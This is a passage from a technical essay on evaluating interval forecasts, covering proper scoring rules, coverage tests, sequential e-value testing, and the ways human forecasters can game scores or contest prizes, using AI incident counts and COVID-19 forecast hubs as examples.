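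Askanazi and colleagues call the problem of comparing interval forecasts "perhaps unsolvable" and recommend asking forecasters for whole distributions instead. Their pessimism is supported by a theorem that no score elicits the shortest range for broad classes of belief.

### Asking for central ranges

The organiser can remove much of the difficulty by naming the quantiles in advance. Askanazi and colleagues accept that Winkler's score is reasonable when the evaluator knows that all the ranges leave equal probability on each side. Their negative result concerns an evaluator who does not know this. For a symmetric belief with one peak, such as a normal distribution, the central range is also the shortest, so asking for it does not widen the forecast. In the lopsided beta example, the central range is 0.174 wide, about 35% wider than the shortest one, which seems a small drawback given that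 the score is proper.

Financial regulators already fix the quantile at which banks must report possible losses. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, developed tests for comparing statistical models at such fixed quantiles. For each forecast, the tests estimate the chance that the range contains the outcome, given all the predictors that any of the models uses. The best model is the one whose chances are closest to the stated rate on average. This method detects when a model's ranges are too wide in good times and too narrow in bad times, a flaw that a test of overall coverage may miss. When Corradi and colleagues applied their tests to forecasts of economic downturns, no rival beat the standard model on quarterly GDP, but some did on monthly industrial production, probably because the monthly series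 is longer and gives the test more power.

Naming the quantiles in new forecasts does not make old ones easier to compare. If two experts published "90% ranges" without explaining how they chose them, the evaluator still faces the problem that Askanazi and colleagues describe.

### Two proper scores, two rankings

Even with central ranges, the ranking of flawed forecasters depends on the organiser's choice of proper score. Suppose a yearly count has a median of 100, its logarithm follows a normal distribution, and 90% of outcomes lie between 19 and 518. Expert C always sets both ends of her range 3.5 times too low, and expert D sets both ends 3 times too high. The table gives their expected scores under the ordinary interval score and its base-10 logarithmic version.

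| 90% range | Coverage | Ordinary score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 19 to 518 | 90% | 842 | 1.79 |
| Expert C, 6 to 148 | 65% | 1,516 | 3.46 |
| Expert D, 58 to 1,554 | 70% | 1,673 | 3.03 |

Both scores rank the correct range first, as proper scores must. The ordinary score ranks expert C above expert D, mainly because D's ranges are more than ten times as wide in absolute terms. The logarithmic score ranks D above C because D's relative error is smaller. These are expected scores, so more data would only make each ranking firmer.

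Before the contest, an organiser who would suffer more from an underestimate than an overestimate should consider which proper score to use. If he tries several afterwards, he can often find one that favours the forecaster he likes.

### Natural and logarithmic scales in epidemic forecasting

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, tested how the scale affects real rankings of epidemic forecasts. They compared seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths every week from many research teams. The models forecast one to four weeks ahead for 32 countries and other locations between March 2021 and December 2022. The researchers calculated the weighted interval score twice, once on the counts themselves and once after adding 1 to every count and taking the logarithm.

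For any single forecast, the models ranked mostly the same on both scales. The rankings differed considerably when scores were averaged over many places and dates, and the two scales agreed less for forecasts further ahead. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the other models' forecasts, came first on both scales. A model that often overshot did better on the logarithmic scale. The Hub's simple baseline model did worse on that scale because its ranges often reached down to zero, which made them extremely wide in relative terms.

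The averages change because large counts dominate them on the natural scale. Bosse and colleagues found that the ensemble's score for case forecasts two weeks ahead grew roughly as the predicted median to the power 0.88. By that estimate, the score for a forecast of 100,000 cases is about 3,000 times the score for a forecast of 10 cases. On the logarithmic scale, the forecast of 10 cases has the larger score, by a factor of only about two.

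The scales also treat the phases of an epidemic differently. On the natural scale, a model is penalized most for predicting further growth just as a large wave turns down, and little for missing the start of a new wave, because counts are still low. This difference follows from exponential growth. If one forecaster overestimates the weekly growth rate by 0.1 and another underestimates it by 0.1, the second forecaster's absolute error after four weeks is only 67% of the first's on the natural scale, while their errors are equal on the logarithmic scale.

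Bracher and colleagues argued for the natural scale because large outbreaks matter most for public health. Bosse and colleagues reply that decision-makers may care just as much about an early warning while numbers are low. Both arguments are sound, and the choice of scale depends on what the forecasts are for. Counts of rare AI harms are small, as they are early in an outbreak, and the logarithmic scale is least reliable for small counts.

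Organisers also have to transform the forecasts and the outcome before scoring, because taking the logarithm of a finished score makes it improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, but a forecaster got the best logged score by claiming 0.9.

### What coverage forecasters achieved

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts that teams sent to the American COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Only one team's 95% ranges contained at least 90% of outcomes at all three levels (national, state and county), and the lowest coverage of any team's 95% ranges was 23%. No team's 50% ranges contained more than 36% of outcomes at any level.

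Coverage of the 95% ranges fell below 50% when cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported case numbers fell outside the ensemble's 95% range in most places, at every horizon from one to four weeks. Average coverage over the whole period would hide how unreliable the ranges were when people needed them most.

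Many models also failed to beat a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count as its median. Only 7 of 22 beat its weighted interval score at state level, and 11 did nationally. Combining models had a similar advantage in forecasts of deaths. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks and found that the ensemble was more consistently accurate than any of the models in it.

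In the M4 competition of 2018, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues asked for 95% ranges on 100,000 time series of ordinary business and economic data. They divided each interval score by the typical past change in its series, so that series with large numbers would not dominate. The two leading methods covered close to 95% of outcomes, but most of the others gave ranges that were too narrow. Dividing by past values keeps the score proper because those values are fixed before anybody forecasts, while dividing by the later outcome generally makes it improper.

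### Pairing scores on the same questions

To compare two forecasters, an evaluator should subtract their scores question by question. A surprising outcome usually worsens both scores, and the subtraction removes much of this shared effect. Suppose each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation between them is 0.8. The differences then have a standard deviation of 12.6, against 28.3 if the forecasters had answered separate sets of similar questions, so pairing gives the same precision with a fifth as many questions per forecaster.

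The most common test for such differences is the Diebold-Mariano test of 1995. In its simplest form, it divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number. With interval scores, a single large miss can decide the result. In a year with 2 to 9 serious AI incidents, expert A's range of 2 to 9 beats expert B's range of 0 to 40 by 33 points. In a year with 30 incidents, A loses by 387 points, which cancels A's gains from almost twelve ordinary years.

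The simple standard error also assumes the questions are independent. Forecasts made several weeks ahead overlap, so one surprise can worsen several scores in a row, and neighbouring states tend to have the same wave. Lopez and colleagues found similar scores in nearby places. Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold-Mariano test has no widely accepted extension for many related series.

In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) recommend averaging all the scores from the same date and then testing the averages. This leaves fewer data points, but the evaluator is less likely to mistake one bad week in fifty states for fifty separate failures.

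Missing forecasts can also mislead. Suppose one forecaster scores 10 on an easy question and 100 on a hard one, while another scores 15 on the easy question and skips the hard one. The second has the better average, 15 against 55, although she did worse on the only question that both answered. The package therefore compares each pair of forecasters only on their shared questions. If θᵢⱼ is the average score of forecaster i divided by that of forecaster j on those questions, the relative skill of forecaster i among M forecasters is the geometric mean

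θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ × θᵢ₂ × … × θᵢₘ)^(1/M).

Evaluators often divide a forecaster's relative skill by that of a baseline. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, uses a standard time-series model as the baseline. A value below 1 then means the forecaster beat the baseline. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues advise comparing only forecasters who answered at least half of the questions, so that every pair has some in common. Even then, evaluators can't tell how a forecaster would have done on the questions she skipped. Dividing by other forecasters' scores also makes the result improper in a strict sense, although practitioners seldom consider this a serious problem.

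### How many questions it takes

Telling 80% coverage from 90% coverage takes about 69 independent questions. The calculation assumes that the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a forecaster whose ranges do cover 90%, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose ranges cover only 80%. The number of questions is

n = [(1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69,

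where 1.645 and 0.842 are the 0.95 and 0.80 quantiles of the standard normal distribution. The formula is slightly optimistic because misses come in whole numbers. With 69 questions, the evaluator has to wait for 12 misses before he can reject the 90% claim, and he then catches the overconfident forecaster 75% of the time. Smaller faults take far longer to detect. Telling 85% from 90% takes about 253 questions.

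Correlation between hits raises the number of questions needed. If questions come in groups of m and any two hits in a group have correlation ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many questions. If each year's ten questions form a group with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The evaluator then needs about 255 questions instead of 69, which takes more than 25 years instead of 7.

Counting hits can sometimes expose a fault in fewer questions than comparing scores. The earlier forecaster with a standard normal belief, who reports her 80% range as a 90% range, has an expected interval score only 0.33 worse than an honest colleague's, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 2.4. With the same error rates as before, a paired test needs about 320 questions to show that she is worse, while counting her misses would expose the same fault after about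 69. An evaluator with few outcomes should therefore report both coverage and scores, and should not rank forecasters on a small difference in average score.

### Checking the results repeatedly

The calculation of 69 questions also assumes that the evaluator checks the results only once, at the end. In practice he will probably check whenever new outcomes arrive, which makes him more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated series of up to 200 fair coin tosses. A standard test with a 5% error rate, applied at five points in each series, wrongly indicated an unfair coin in 16.5% of them.

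Sequential tests based on e-values avoid this problem. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It works like the payoff from a fair bet against the forecaster. Suppose a sceptic starts with one dollar, doubles his money whenever a 90% range misses, and keeps eight-ninths of it whenever one hits. If the ranges cover 90%, he breaks even on average, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, his chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 5%, however often he checks.

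If the ranges cover only 80%, his money typically grows by about 4.5% per question, and he needs roughly 70 questions to reach 20 dollars. But he may be unlucky and have only about 11 dollars after 13 misses in 69 questions, while the fixed test would have rejected the forecaster's claim at 12 misses. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) states that sequential tests of this kind often lose substantial power when the number of questions has a fixed limit.

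Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used e-values to check the calibration of inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Forecasts made 12 months ahead overlap, so multiplying all their e-values together would not give a valid test. The researchers instead split these forecasts into 12 interleaved series, averaged the highest value each series had reached, and raised the threshold from 20 to about 135. Some of their more elaborate economic models were overconfident around the 2008 financial crisis and the inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the full sample can overlook such episodes, especially if a model first forecasts too low and later too high.

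Their method tests calibration, but an evaluator can build a similar bet on score differences. Once the number of incidents exceeds both experts' upper bounds, each further incident adds 20 points to both interval scores, so the gap between them stops growing. Expert A can beat expert B by at most 33 points in a year and can lose by at most 587, which happens if there are 40 or more incidents. Someone betting on A must not lose more than he has in the worst year, so he can stake at most 1/587 of his money per point. In an ordinary year, A wins by 33 points and he earns 5.6%. Even if every year were ordinary, he would need 55 years to reach the threshold of multiplying his money by 20.

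## How interval scores can be gamed

Comparing scores assumes that forecasters report the ranges they believe in. A forecaster may do better by reporting a different range, either because the scoring rule is improper or because she cares about something besides her expected score. In the crudest case, the only target is 90% coverage, and she can meet it exactly by giving nine ranges from zero to a billion and one absurd range that is sure to miss. Penalizing width prevents this, but the ranges she reports then depend on how the organiser penalizes misses.

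### A flat fine for every miss

Suppose an organiser charges the width of the range plus 20 points for any miss, however small. A forecaster's belief is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and her range extends k standard deviations either side of the mean. Her expected penalty is

2kσ + 40(1 − Φ(k)),

because each side of the range leaves out a probability of 1 − Φ(k). The derivative with respect to k is 2σ − 40φ(k), so the best range has φ(k) = σ/20.

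If σ is 1, she needs φ(k) = 0.05, which gives k = 2.04 and a range with 96% coverage. If σ is 10, she would need φ(k) = 0.5, but the normal density never exceeds 0.399. The derivative is then positive for every k, so widening the range always worsens her expected score, and her best report is a single number.

| Standard deviation of her belief | Best report | Coverage | Expected penalty | Expected penalty of the honest 90% range |
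|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.04 | 96% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 2.06 | ±3.39 | 90% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | ±4.83 | 67% | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| 10 | a single number | 0% | 20.0 | 34.9 |

A rule that penalizes every miss equally encourages forecasters to give ranges that are too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones, so it would hide experts' uncertainty about poorly understood risks. The interval score fixes this by increasing the penalty with the distance of the miss, but then a forecaster can lose any number of points on a single surprising outcome.

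### Capped penalties

An organiser may want to limit that penalty. Suppose he uses the interval score for 90% ranges but caps the penalty for a miss at 100 points, which is reached at five units. If the forecaster raises her upper bound by a small step, her penalty for width still grows by one step. But her penalty for a miss now falls by 20 steps only if the outcome lies within five units above the bound, because the penalty for anything higher stays at 100. Her best upper bound therefore leaves a 5% probability, by her own estimate, that the outcome falls in the five units just above it, however much probability lies beyond.

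If a forecaster's belief is normal with a standard deviation of 10, her best report is an 85% range. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 40, her best report is a single number. The cap makes ranges too narrow, especially when extreme outcomes are plausible.

Capping the outcome instead of the penalty avoids this. The organiser could announce that he will treat every count above 50 as 50. The score stays proper because Gneiting and Raftery allow any scale that never decreases. If the bounds also lie between 0 and 50, the worst possible score for a 90% range is 1,000. However, forecasters then can't distinguish 60 incidents from 6,000 in their forecasts.

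### The coverage-width criterion

Abbas Khosravi and colleagues proposed another improper rule, the coverage-width criterion, and used it for forecasts of electricity demand, prices and wind power. It combines width with coverage, as *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) explains, and judges a whole record of ranges. If W is their average width, p the stated rate and p̂ the observed coverage, it is

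CWC = W if p̂ ≥ p,

CWC = W × [1 + exp(η(p − p̂))] if p̂ < p,

where lower is better and η is a positive number that the evaluator chooses.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, showed that the criterion can rate useless ranges above perfect ones. In their example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and cluster near the two ends. The correct central 90% range runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its criterion value is its width, 0.966. A second forecaster reports the full range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten, at random, and the single number 0.5 otherwise. She also has 90% coverage, but her average width is 0.9, so the criterion rates her forecasts as better. The interval score ranks the two correctly, with expected scores of about 0.98 for the correct range and 1.65 for the second forecaster's ranges.

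A forecaster can exploit the formula even more simply by always reporting a single number. Because the formula multiplies everything by the average width, which is then zero, she gets a perfect score of zero even if she is never right.

An honest forecaster has the opposite temptation, to widen her ranges, because the penalty starts abruptly. With η at 50, 89 hits in 100 ranges multiply her average width by 2.65, while 90 hits leave it unchanged. Even if her ranges are exactly right, she has a 42% chance of getting fewer than 90 hits, so she can improve her expected score by widening them. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) gives an example of two sets of ranges with similar coverage. The wider set scored 0.300, which is better than the much narrower set's 1.212.

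Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to the critics in *Closure to the Discussion of "Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts"*, and the criterion is still in use. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the primary measure of its results, with η set to 50. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) also discusses it but describes Winkler's score as a better fit. Switching to Winkler's score has few drawbacks, although an evaluator who must guarantee 90% coverage, for example to meet a regulation, still has to check coverage separately.

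### Greenberg's training rules

Greenberg knowingly gave up propriety. His training app, Calibrate Your Judgment, made with the Open Philanthropy Project, shows users a score after each of thousands of practice questions. He expected people to learn faster if they could tell at a glance whether a forecast was good, so he wanted hits to earn points and misses to lose them. He also wanted to correct the features of the proper scores that had confused users, such as rewarding outcomes at the middle and the edge of a range equally.

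No proper rule for central ranges can do all this. Under the general formula for such rules, the part of a hit's score that depends on the outcome is the same for every range that contains the outcome. A proper rule therefore can't favour a range because the outcome fell near its middle. Greenberg dropped propriety only for ranges. He kept it for questions with a right or wrong answer, where he could reconcile it with most of his other aims.

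His Distance rule, for answers of similar size, gives a hit at x

40 × (U − x)(x − L)/(U − L)² ÷ [1 + (U − L)/100]

points, where L and U are the bounds. The most a user can earn is 10 points, for a very narrow range centred on the answer. For a 90% range, a miss loses

20r + sr/(1 + r)

points, where r is the distance of the miss divided by 100 and s is the width divided by 100. The loss stops at 57.27 points, the most a user can lose on a true-or-false question. The app also adds 0.4 to each end of the range before scoring, so that an outcome exactly on the edge earns something. The Order of Magnitude rule is the same formula with ratios in place of distances.

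Both rules can reward users for giving ranges wider than their honest ones, because the outcome then falls closer to the center relative to the range's width. Suppose a user's belief about the year of an event is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years. Under the Distance rule, her honest 90% range of about ±16 years earns 5.2 points on average, but ±25 years, which is really her 99% range, earns 5.6. If her standard deviation is one year, the range with the highest average score is about ±4.5 years, compared with her honest range of ±1.6 years.

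This is probably harmless in an app that offers no prizes. Users can also see how often they are right at each confidence level, so someone who widened all her ranges could notice that they contain too many answers. An organiser who wants the benefits of both could show Greenberg's points and rank users by the interval score, but he would then have to explain why a user with more points sometimes ranks lower.

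### Prizes for the top rank

Proper rules can also fail if the reward is not the score itself. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that, outside experiments, organisers rarely pay forecasters their scores. Most contests reward only the top ranks, so a forecaster's expected reward depends on their chance of beating the others.

Suppose two forecasters have the same standard normal belief, and the better interval score on one question wins a prize. If both report the honest range of −1.645 to 1.645, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one instead reports −1.60 to 1.68, her range is slightly narrower and misses by less when the outcome is very high. She beats her rival unless the outcome is below about −1.60, so her chance of winning rises to about 95%. Her expected score worsens by less than 0.1%, because the expected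 score is nearly flat near the honest range.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, proved a similar result for probabilities. A forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

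Adding questions makes gaming less rewarding, but only up to a point. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a forecaster who knows the true distributions and competes with 30 others on five questions. If she reports honestly, she finishes in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the spread of two of her forecasts raises this to 17.3%. Once there are about ten questions, she gains much less from distorting any one forecast.

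Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honesty is not always the best strategy in a long contest, although many people assume it is. In their example, one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, while her rivals know nothing and always report 50%. With quadratic scores, she wins with honest reports only if more than 70% of events go the way she considers likely. If she moves halfway towards her rivals and reports 70% or 30%, she needs only more than 60%. She gives up some expected score to protect her lead. Expert A might similarly widen her incident ranges if she were well ahead of colleagues who gave wide ones. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay roughly truthful if both could win and neither can predict the other's report well.

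Relative rewards also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen report that the organisers of a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes started requiring at least three comments from each participant because so few people took part in the first round. One leading forecaster told them that he had commented less over time because sharing hurt his chances.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give strict incentives for honesty if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. They instead propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters has a 1/n chance of winning the prize, plus 1/n times the difference between her score and the others' average. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, with higher being better. Each forecaster's chance of winning is then itself a proper score, so honesty maximizes it. The lottery builds on Kilgour and Gerchak's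 *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), whose scoring rule pays each forecaster the difference between her score and the others' average.

Luck plays a large part in the lottery, and even a perfect forecaster among n forecasters has at most a 2/n chance of winning. The interval score also has to be bounded, for instance by capping counts at 50. If six incidents occur, expert A scores 7 and expert B scores 40, where the worst possible score is 1,000. Expert A's chance of winning the prize is only 51.65%.

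Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster almost certainly wins in the long run. But if expert A had a 51.65% chance of winning each lottery, she would need about 2,500 questions for a 95% chance of the prize. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proposes a contest that allows small distortions to get results faster. The number of questions it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, but halving the permitted gap between the winner and the best forecaster requires about four times as many questions.

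### Choosing questions and timing forecasts

A forecaster who may skip questions can improve her average score without improving any forecast. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the Brier score, and the same reasoning applies to ranges. If her belief is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an honest 90% range has an expected interval score of 4.13σ, where lower is better. If her average score is 10, she should skip every question on which σ exceeds about 2.4, even if she knows more about it than anyone else. The ranges she gives are honest, but the organiser gets none from her for the risks she is most uncertain about.

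Adding up points relative to the crowd has the opposite effect. Sempere and Lawsen show that copying the crowd's average forecast then earns at least as many points as skipping a question, even for someone who knows nothing about it. This is also true of interval scores, because a range with averaged bounds never scores worse than the average of the separate scores. With 12 incidents, expert A scores 67 and expert B scores 40, but the average of their ranges, 1 to 24.5, scores 23.5. Copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news.

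An organiser can require forecasters to answer every question, but some answers will then be careless guesses. The organiser could instead give anyone who skips a question the score of a baseline forecast, if there is a reasonable baseline for each question.

The way a platform averages scores over time can distort forecasts even more. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was improper. It divided a forecaster's accumulated score by the time the question had actually been open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks decides the whole score, but if not, it counts for only 2/52 of it. The best initial report is

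0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%,

although the forecaster believes 10%. Applied to ranges, the same averaging would tilt them towards outcomes that settle a question early. Dividing by the scheduled year in both cases restores the honest report, but an early warning that proves correct then has little effect on the final score.

Forecasters can also neglect distant outcomes for personal reasons. Sempere and Lawsen quote a successful forecaster on a question that could resolve "yes" soon but "no" only after about five years. He wrote that he would get many points for a "yes" and would probably no longer care about his score by the time of a "no".

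### Risk aversion

Contest prizes encourage gambling, but paying forecasters directly by score can make them too cautious. Propriety assumes that a forecaster values every point equally, and someone who fears large losses will widen her range to avoid the heavy penalty for a miss. Suppose she would accept a sure loss of 6.2 points to avoid a coin toss between losing 10 points and losing nothing. If her aversion to risk is the same at every level of loss (an exponential utility function) and her belief is standard normal, her best report for a 90% range is ±2.08, which she believes has a 96% chance of containing the true value. An organiser who took her ranges at face value would think that she knew less than she does.

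Paying the forecaster in lottery tickets removes this distortion. Her score sets her chance of winning a single fixed prize, and she prefers a higher chance however cautious she is. Witkowski and colleagues point out that their contest lottery has this advantage automatically. As before, the score must be bounded, and differences in skill translate into small differences in the chance of winning. Paying less per point also reduces the distortion but gives her less reason to think carefully.

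### Mixed units and ratios to a benchmark

The sum of interval scores from several questions is still proper, but it can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose expert A scores 7 on incidents and 30 on financial damage, measured in millions of dollars, while expert B scores 40 and 28. Lower scores are better, so expert A wins by 37 to 68. If the organiser measures the damage in thousands of dollars instead, expert B wins by 28,040 to 30,007 with the same forecasts.

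An expert who cares about her expected total still does best by reporting her honest ranges, but she has reason to spend nearly all her effort on the question with the largest numbers. If only the winner gets a prize, that question may also decide the contest, which brings back the incentive to gamble. The logarithmic version of the score avoids the problem, but zero counts have no logarithm. Dividing each score by the typical size of past changes, as in the M4 competition, also works, but new risks seldom have a long enough history.

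Another common solution is to divide by the score of a benchmark forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even if the original score is proper. When the outcome is extreme, the benchmark scores badly too, and dividing by its score shrinks the forecaster's penalty. Suppose the benchmark gives the correct 90% range for a standard normal outcome, and an organiser averages the ratios from each question. The forecaster's best report is then about ±1.43, which is only an 85% range.

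Skill scores usually divide average scores instead of averaging the ratios from individual forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy, who showed in 1973 that a forecaster's gain in Brier skill score from misreporting then becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. There may never be enough independent forecasts of rare harms for this to happen. Subtracting the benchmark's score instead never adds an incentive to misreport, because the forecaster can't affect that score, but the result still depends on the units.

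### Forecasters who can influence the outcome

According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), the explicit assumption that neither the forecaster nor the organiser can influence the event goes back to McCarthy's 1956 paper. But an employee of an AI laboratory may be able to influence incidents and how the laboratory reports them.

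If such an employee gives a 90% range of 2 to 9 incidents and 12 occur, delaying three of the reports until after the count would improve her score from 67 to 7. Each incident she keeps out of the count lowers her score by 20 points as long as the total is above her upper bound, or by 200 points for a 99% range. With full control over the count, she could forecast exactly 5, report only the first five incidents and get a perfect score. Her ranges would become narrower while the records became less reliable.

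If a forecaster also counts the events, the organiser can give the counting to someone else or exclude her from the forecast, but insiders often know the most. Audits are another option. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies experts whose forecasts can change the probability of a yes-or-no event, and finds that strictly proper rules fail to keep them honest even if lying carries a penalty. It proposes simple rules that make the true probability the best report. But it assumes that an audit is more likely the further a forecast is from the true probability, and the auditor may have no way of knowing that probability.

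An honest forecast can also make itself wrong by changing the outcome. If the expert warns of 10 to 30 incidents and a laboratory pauses training in response, no incidents occur and she scores 220. If she predicts 0 to 2 instead, training continues, about 20 incidents occur and she scores about 362.

An expert can make two conditional forecasts, such as "10 to 30 incidents if training continues, 0 to 2 if it pauses", and the organiser scores only the one whose condition comes true. But an expert who wants a pause could then predict 100 to 300 incidents if training continues. If the laboratory believed her and paused, that forecast would never be scored, so she would not be penalised for exaggerating.

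### Forecasters with a stake in the estimate

A low estimate may help the forecaster's employer avoid regulation or attract investors. Suppose expert A loses $100 for each point of her interval score, and her employer offers her $300 for each incident she takes off her upper bound. Her honest range is 2 to 9, based on a Poisson distribution with a mean of five. Reporting 2 to 7 raises her expected score from 9.0 to 11.1, which costs her about $200. Her employer pays her $600, so she is about $400 better off.

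The general result follows from the derivative of the interval score. If lowering the upper bound by one unit brings an outside gain worth g points, her best upper bound satisfies

P(Y > u) = (1 + g)/20.

Without an outside gain, she puts 5% of her probability above the bound. Here g is 3, so she puts 20% above it. If g is 9, the bound she reports as her 95% point is her median. The gain could also come from a promotion or from avoiding an argument with her manager, and an organiser is unlikely to see either.

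Charging more per point can offset the outside gain. In this example, the organiser would have to charge about $830 per point before the expert returned to an upper bound of 9. At that rate, an honest expert would lose about $56,000 in a year with 12 incidents. Few people would accept such terms, and those who did would have a strong reason to widen their ranges out of caution.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep experts honest even when they have an interest in the decision. Its example is a hiring committee, whose estimates of which candidates would accept an offer affect who receives one. But an organiser must know how large an interest is to cancel it exactly. Disclosing interests publicly or using forecasters from outside the industry requires less information, although outsiders may know less about the incidents.

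## Ranges for rare incidents and unobserved rates

When incidents are rare enough, an expert's range can hide most of what she believes, even if she has no reason to misreport. Suppose organisers ask for a 90% range for the number of AI incidents next year that kill at least 1,000 people. One expert thinks such incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years on average. Another puts the rate at 0.005, or one every 200 years, but both should report "0 to 0".

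The upper bound of a central 90% range is the 0.95 quantile, which is zero whenever the chance of a year without incidents is at least 95%. Under a Poisson distribution with a rate of λ incidents per year, that chance is e^(−λ), so the honest range is 0 to 0 for every rate up to about 0.051. Two experts whose rates are both below that threshold get the same score whatever happens, even if their rates differ by a factor of ten. Every rate from 0.051 to about 0.355 gives the range 0 to 1, so an expert who expects an incident every 19 years reports the same range as one who expects an incident every three years.

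The expected scores are easy to calculate. With the range 0 to 0, every incident costs 20 points, so the expected score is 20λ. With the range 0 to 1, the forecaster pays one point for width and 20 points for every incident after the first, which gives

1 + 20(λ − 1 + e^(−λ)).

| True yearly rate | Expected score of 0 to 0 | Expected score of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.004 |
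| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.37 |

Lower scores are better, so 0 to 0 is the best range at the first three rates and 0 to 1 is the best at the last, as it should be under a proper rule. But the better range may take years to build up a lower total score. At a rate of 0.2, 82% of years pass without an incident, and in each of them the overconfident range of 0 to 0 scores 0 while the honest range of 0 to 1 scores 1. A forecaster who always reports 0 to 0 has a 37% chance of still being ahead after five years.

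### Correct ranges that fail coverage tests

When the outcome is a whole number, a range's coverage can also differ from its stated rate. Brehmer and Gneiting consider a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. A forecaster who knows these probabilities has to give a central 80% range. Because exactly 10% of the probability lies at 0 and exactly 10% at 3, both 0 and 1 qualify as the 0.1 quantile and both 2 and 3 as the 0.9 quantile, so four ranges are correct.

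| Range | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

For 80% ranges, a forecaster loses 10 points for each unit by which the range misses the outcome, and one point for each unit of width. Extending the range by one unit loses one point but removes a 10% chance of losing 10, so the expected score stays the same. An organiser can ask forecasters to choose the shortest of the correct ranges, but choosing it won't improve their expected score.

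Exact ties like these are unusual, but coverage often exceeds the stated rate. If the yearly rate is 0.02, the correct 90% range of 0 to 0 contains 98% of outcomes. Christoffersen's coverage test compares the share of hits with 90%, so it eventually rejects these correct ranges. Nineteen hits in a row give a statistic of 4.0, above the threshold of 3.84, and a forecaster who knows the true rate has a 68% chance of such a run in her first 19 years. Rejection takes longer when incidents are more common. Expert A's range of 2 to 9 covers 93% of outcomes if the rate is five, and she would typically need about 410 such forecasts to fail the test.

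Testing for "at least 90%" coverage instead doesn't help because, as Brehmer and Gneiting point out, the test then can't detect ranges that are too wide. Comparing forecasters by a proper score remains valid. An evaluator who also wants to test calibration could ask each expert for the probability that her range will contain the outcome, and compare her coverage with that probability instead of 90%.

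### Tail features that no score can elicit

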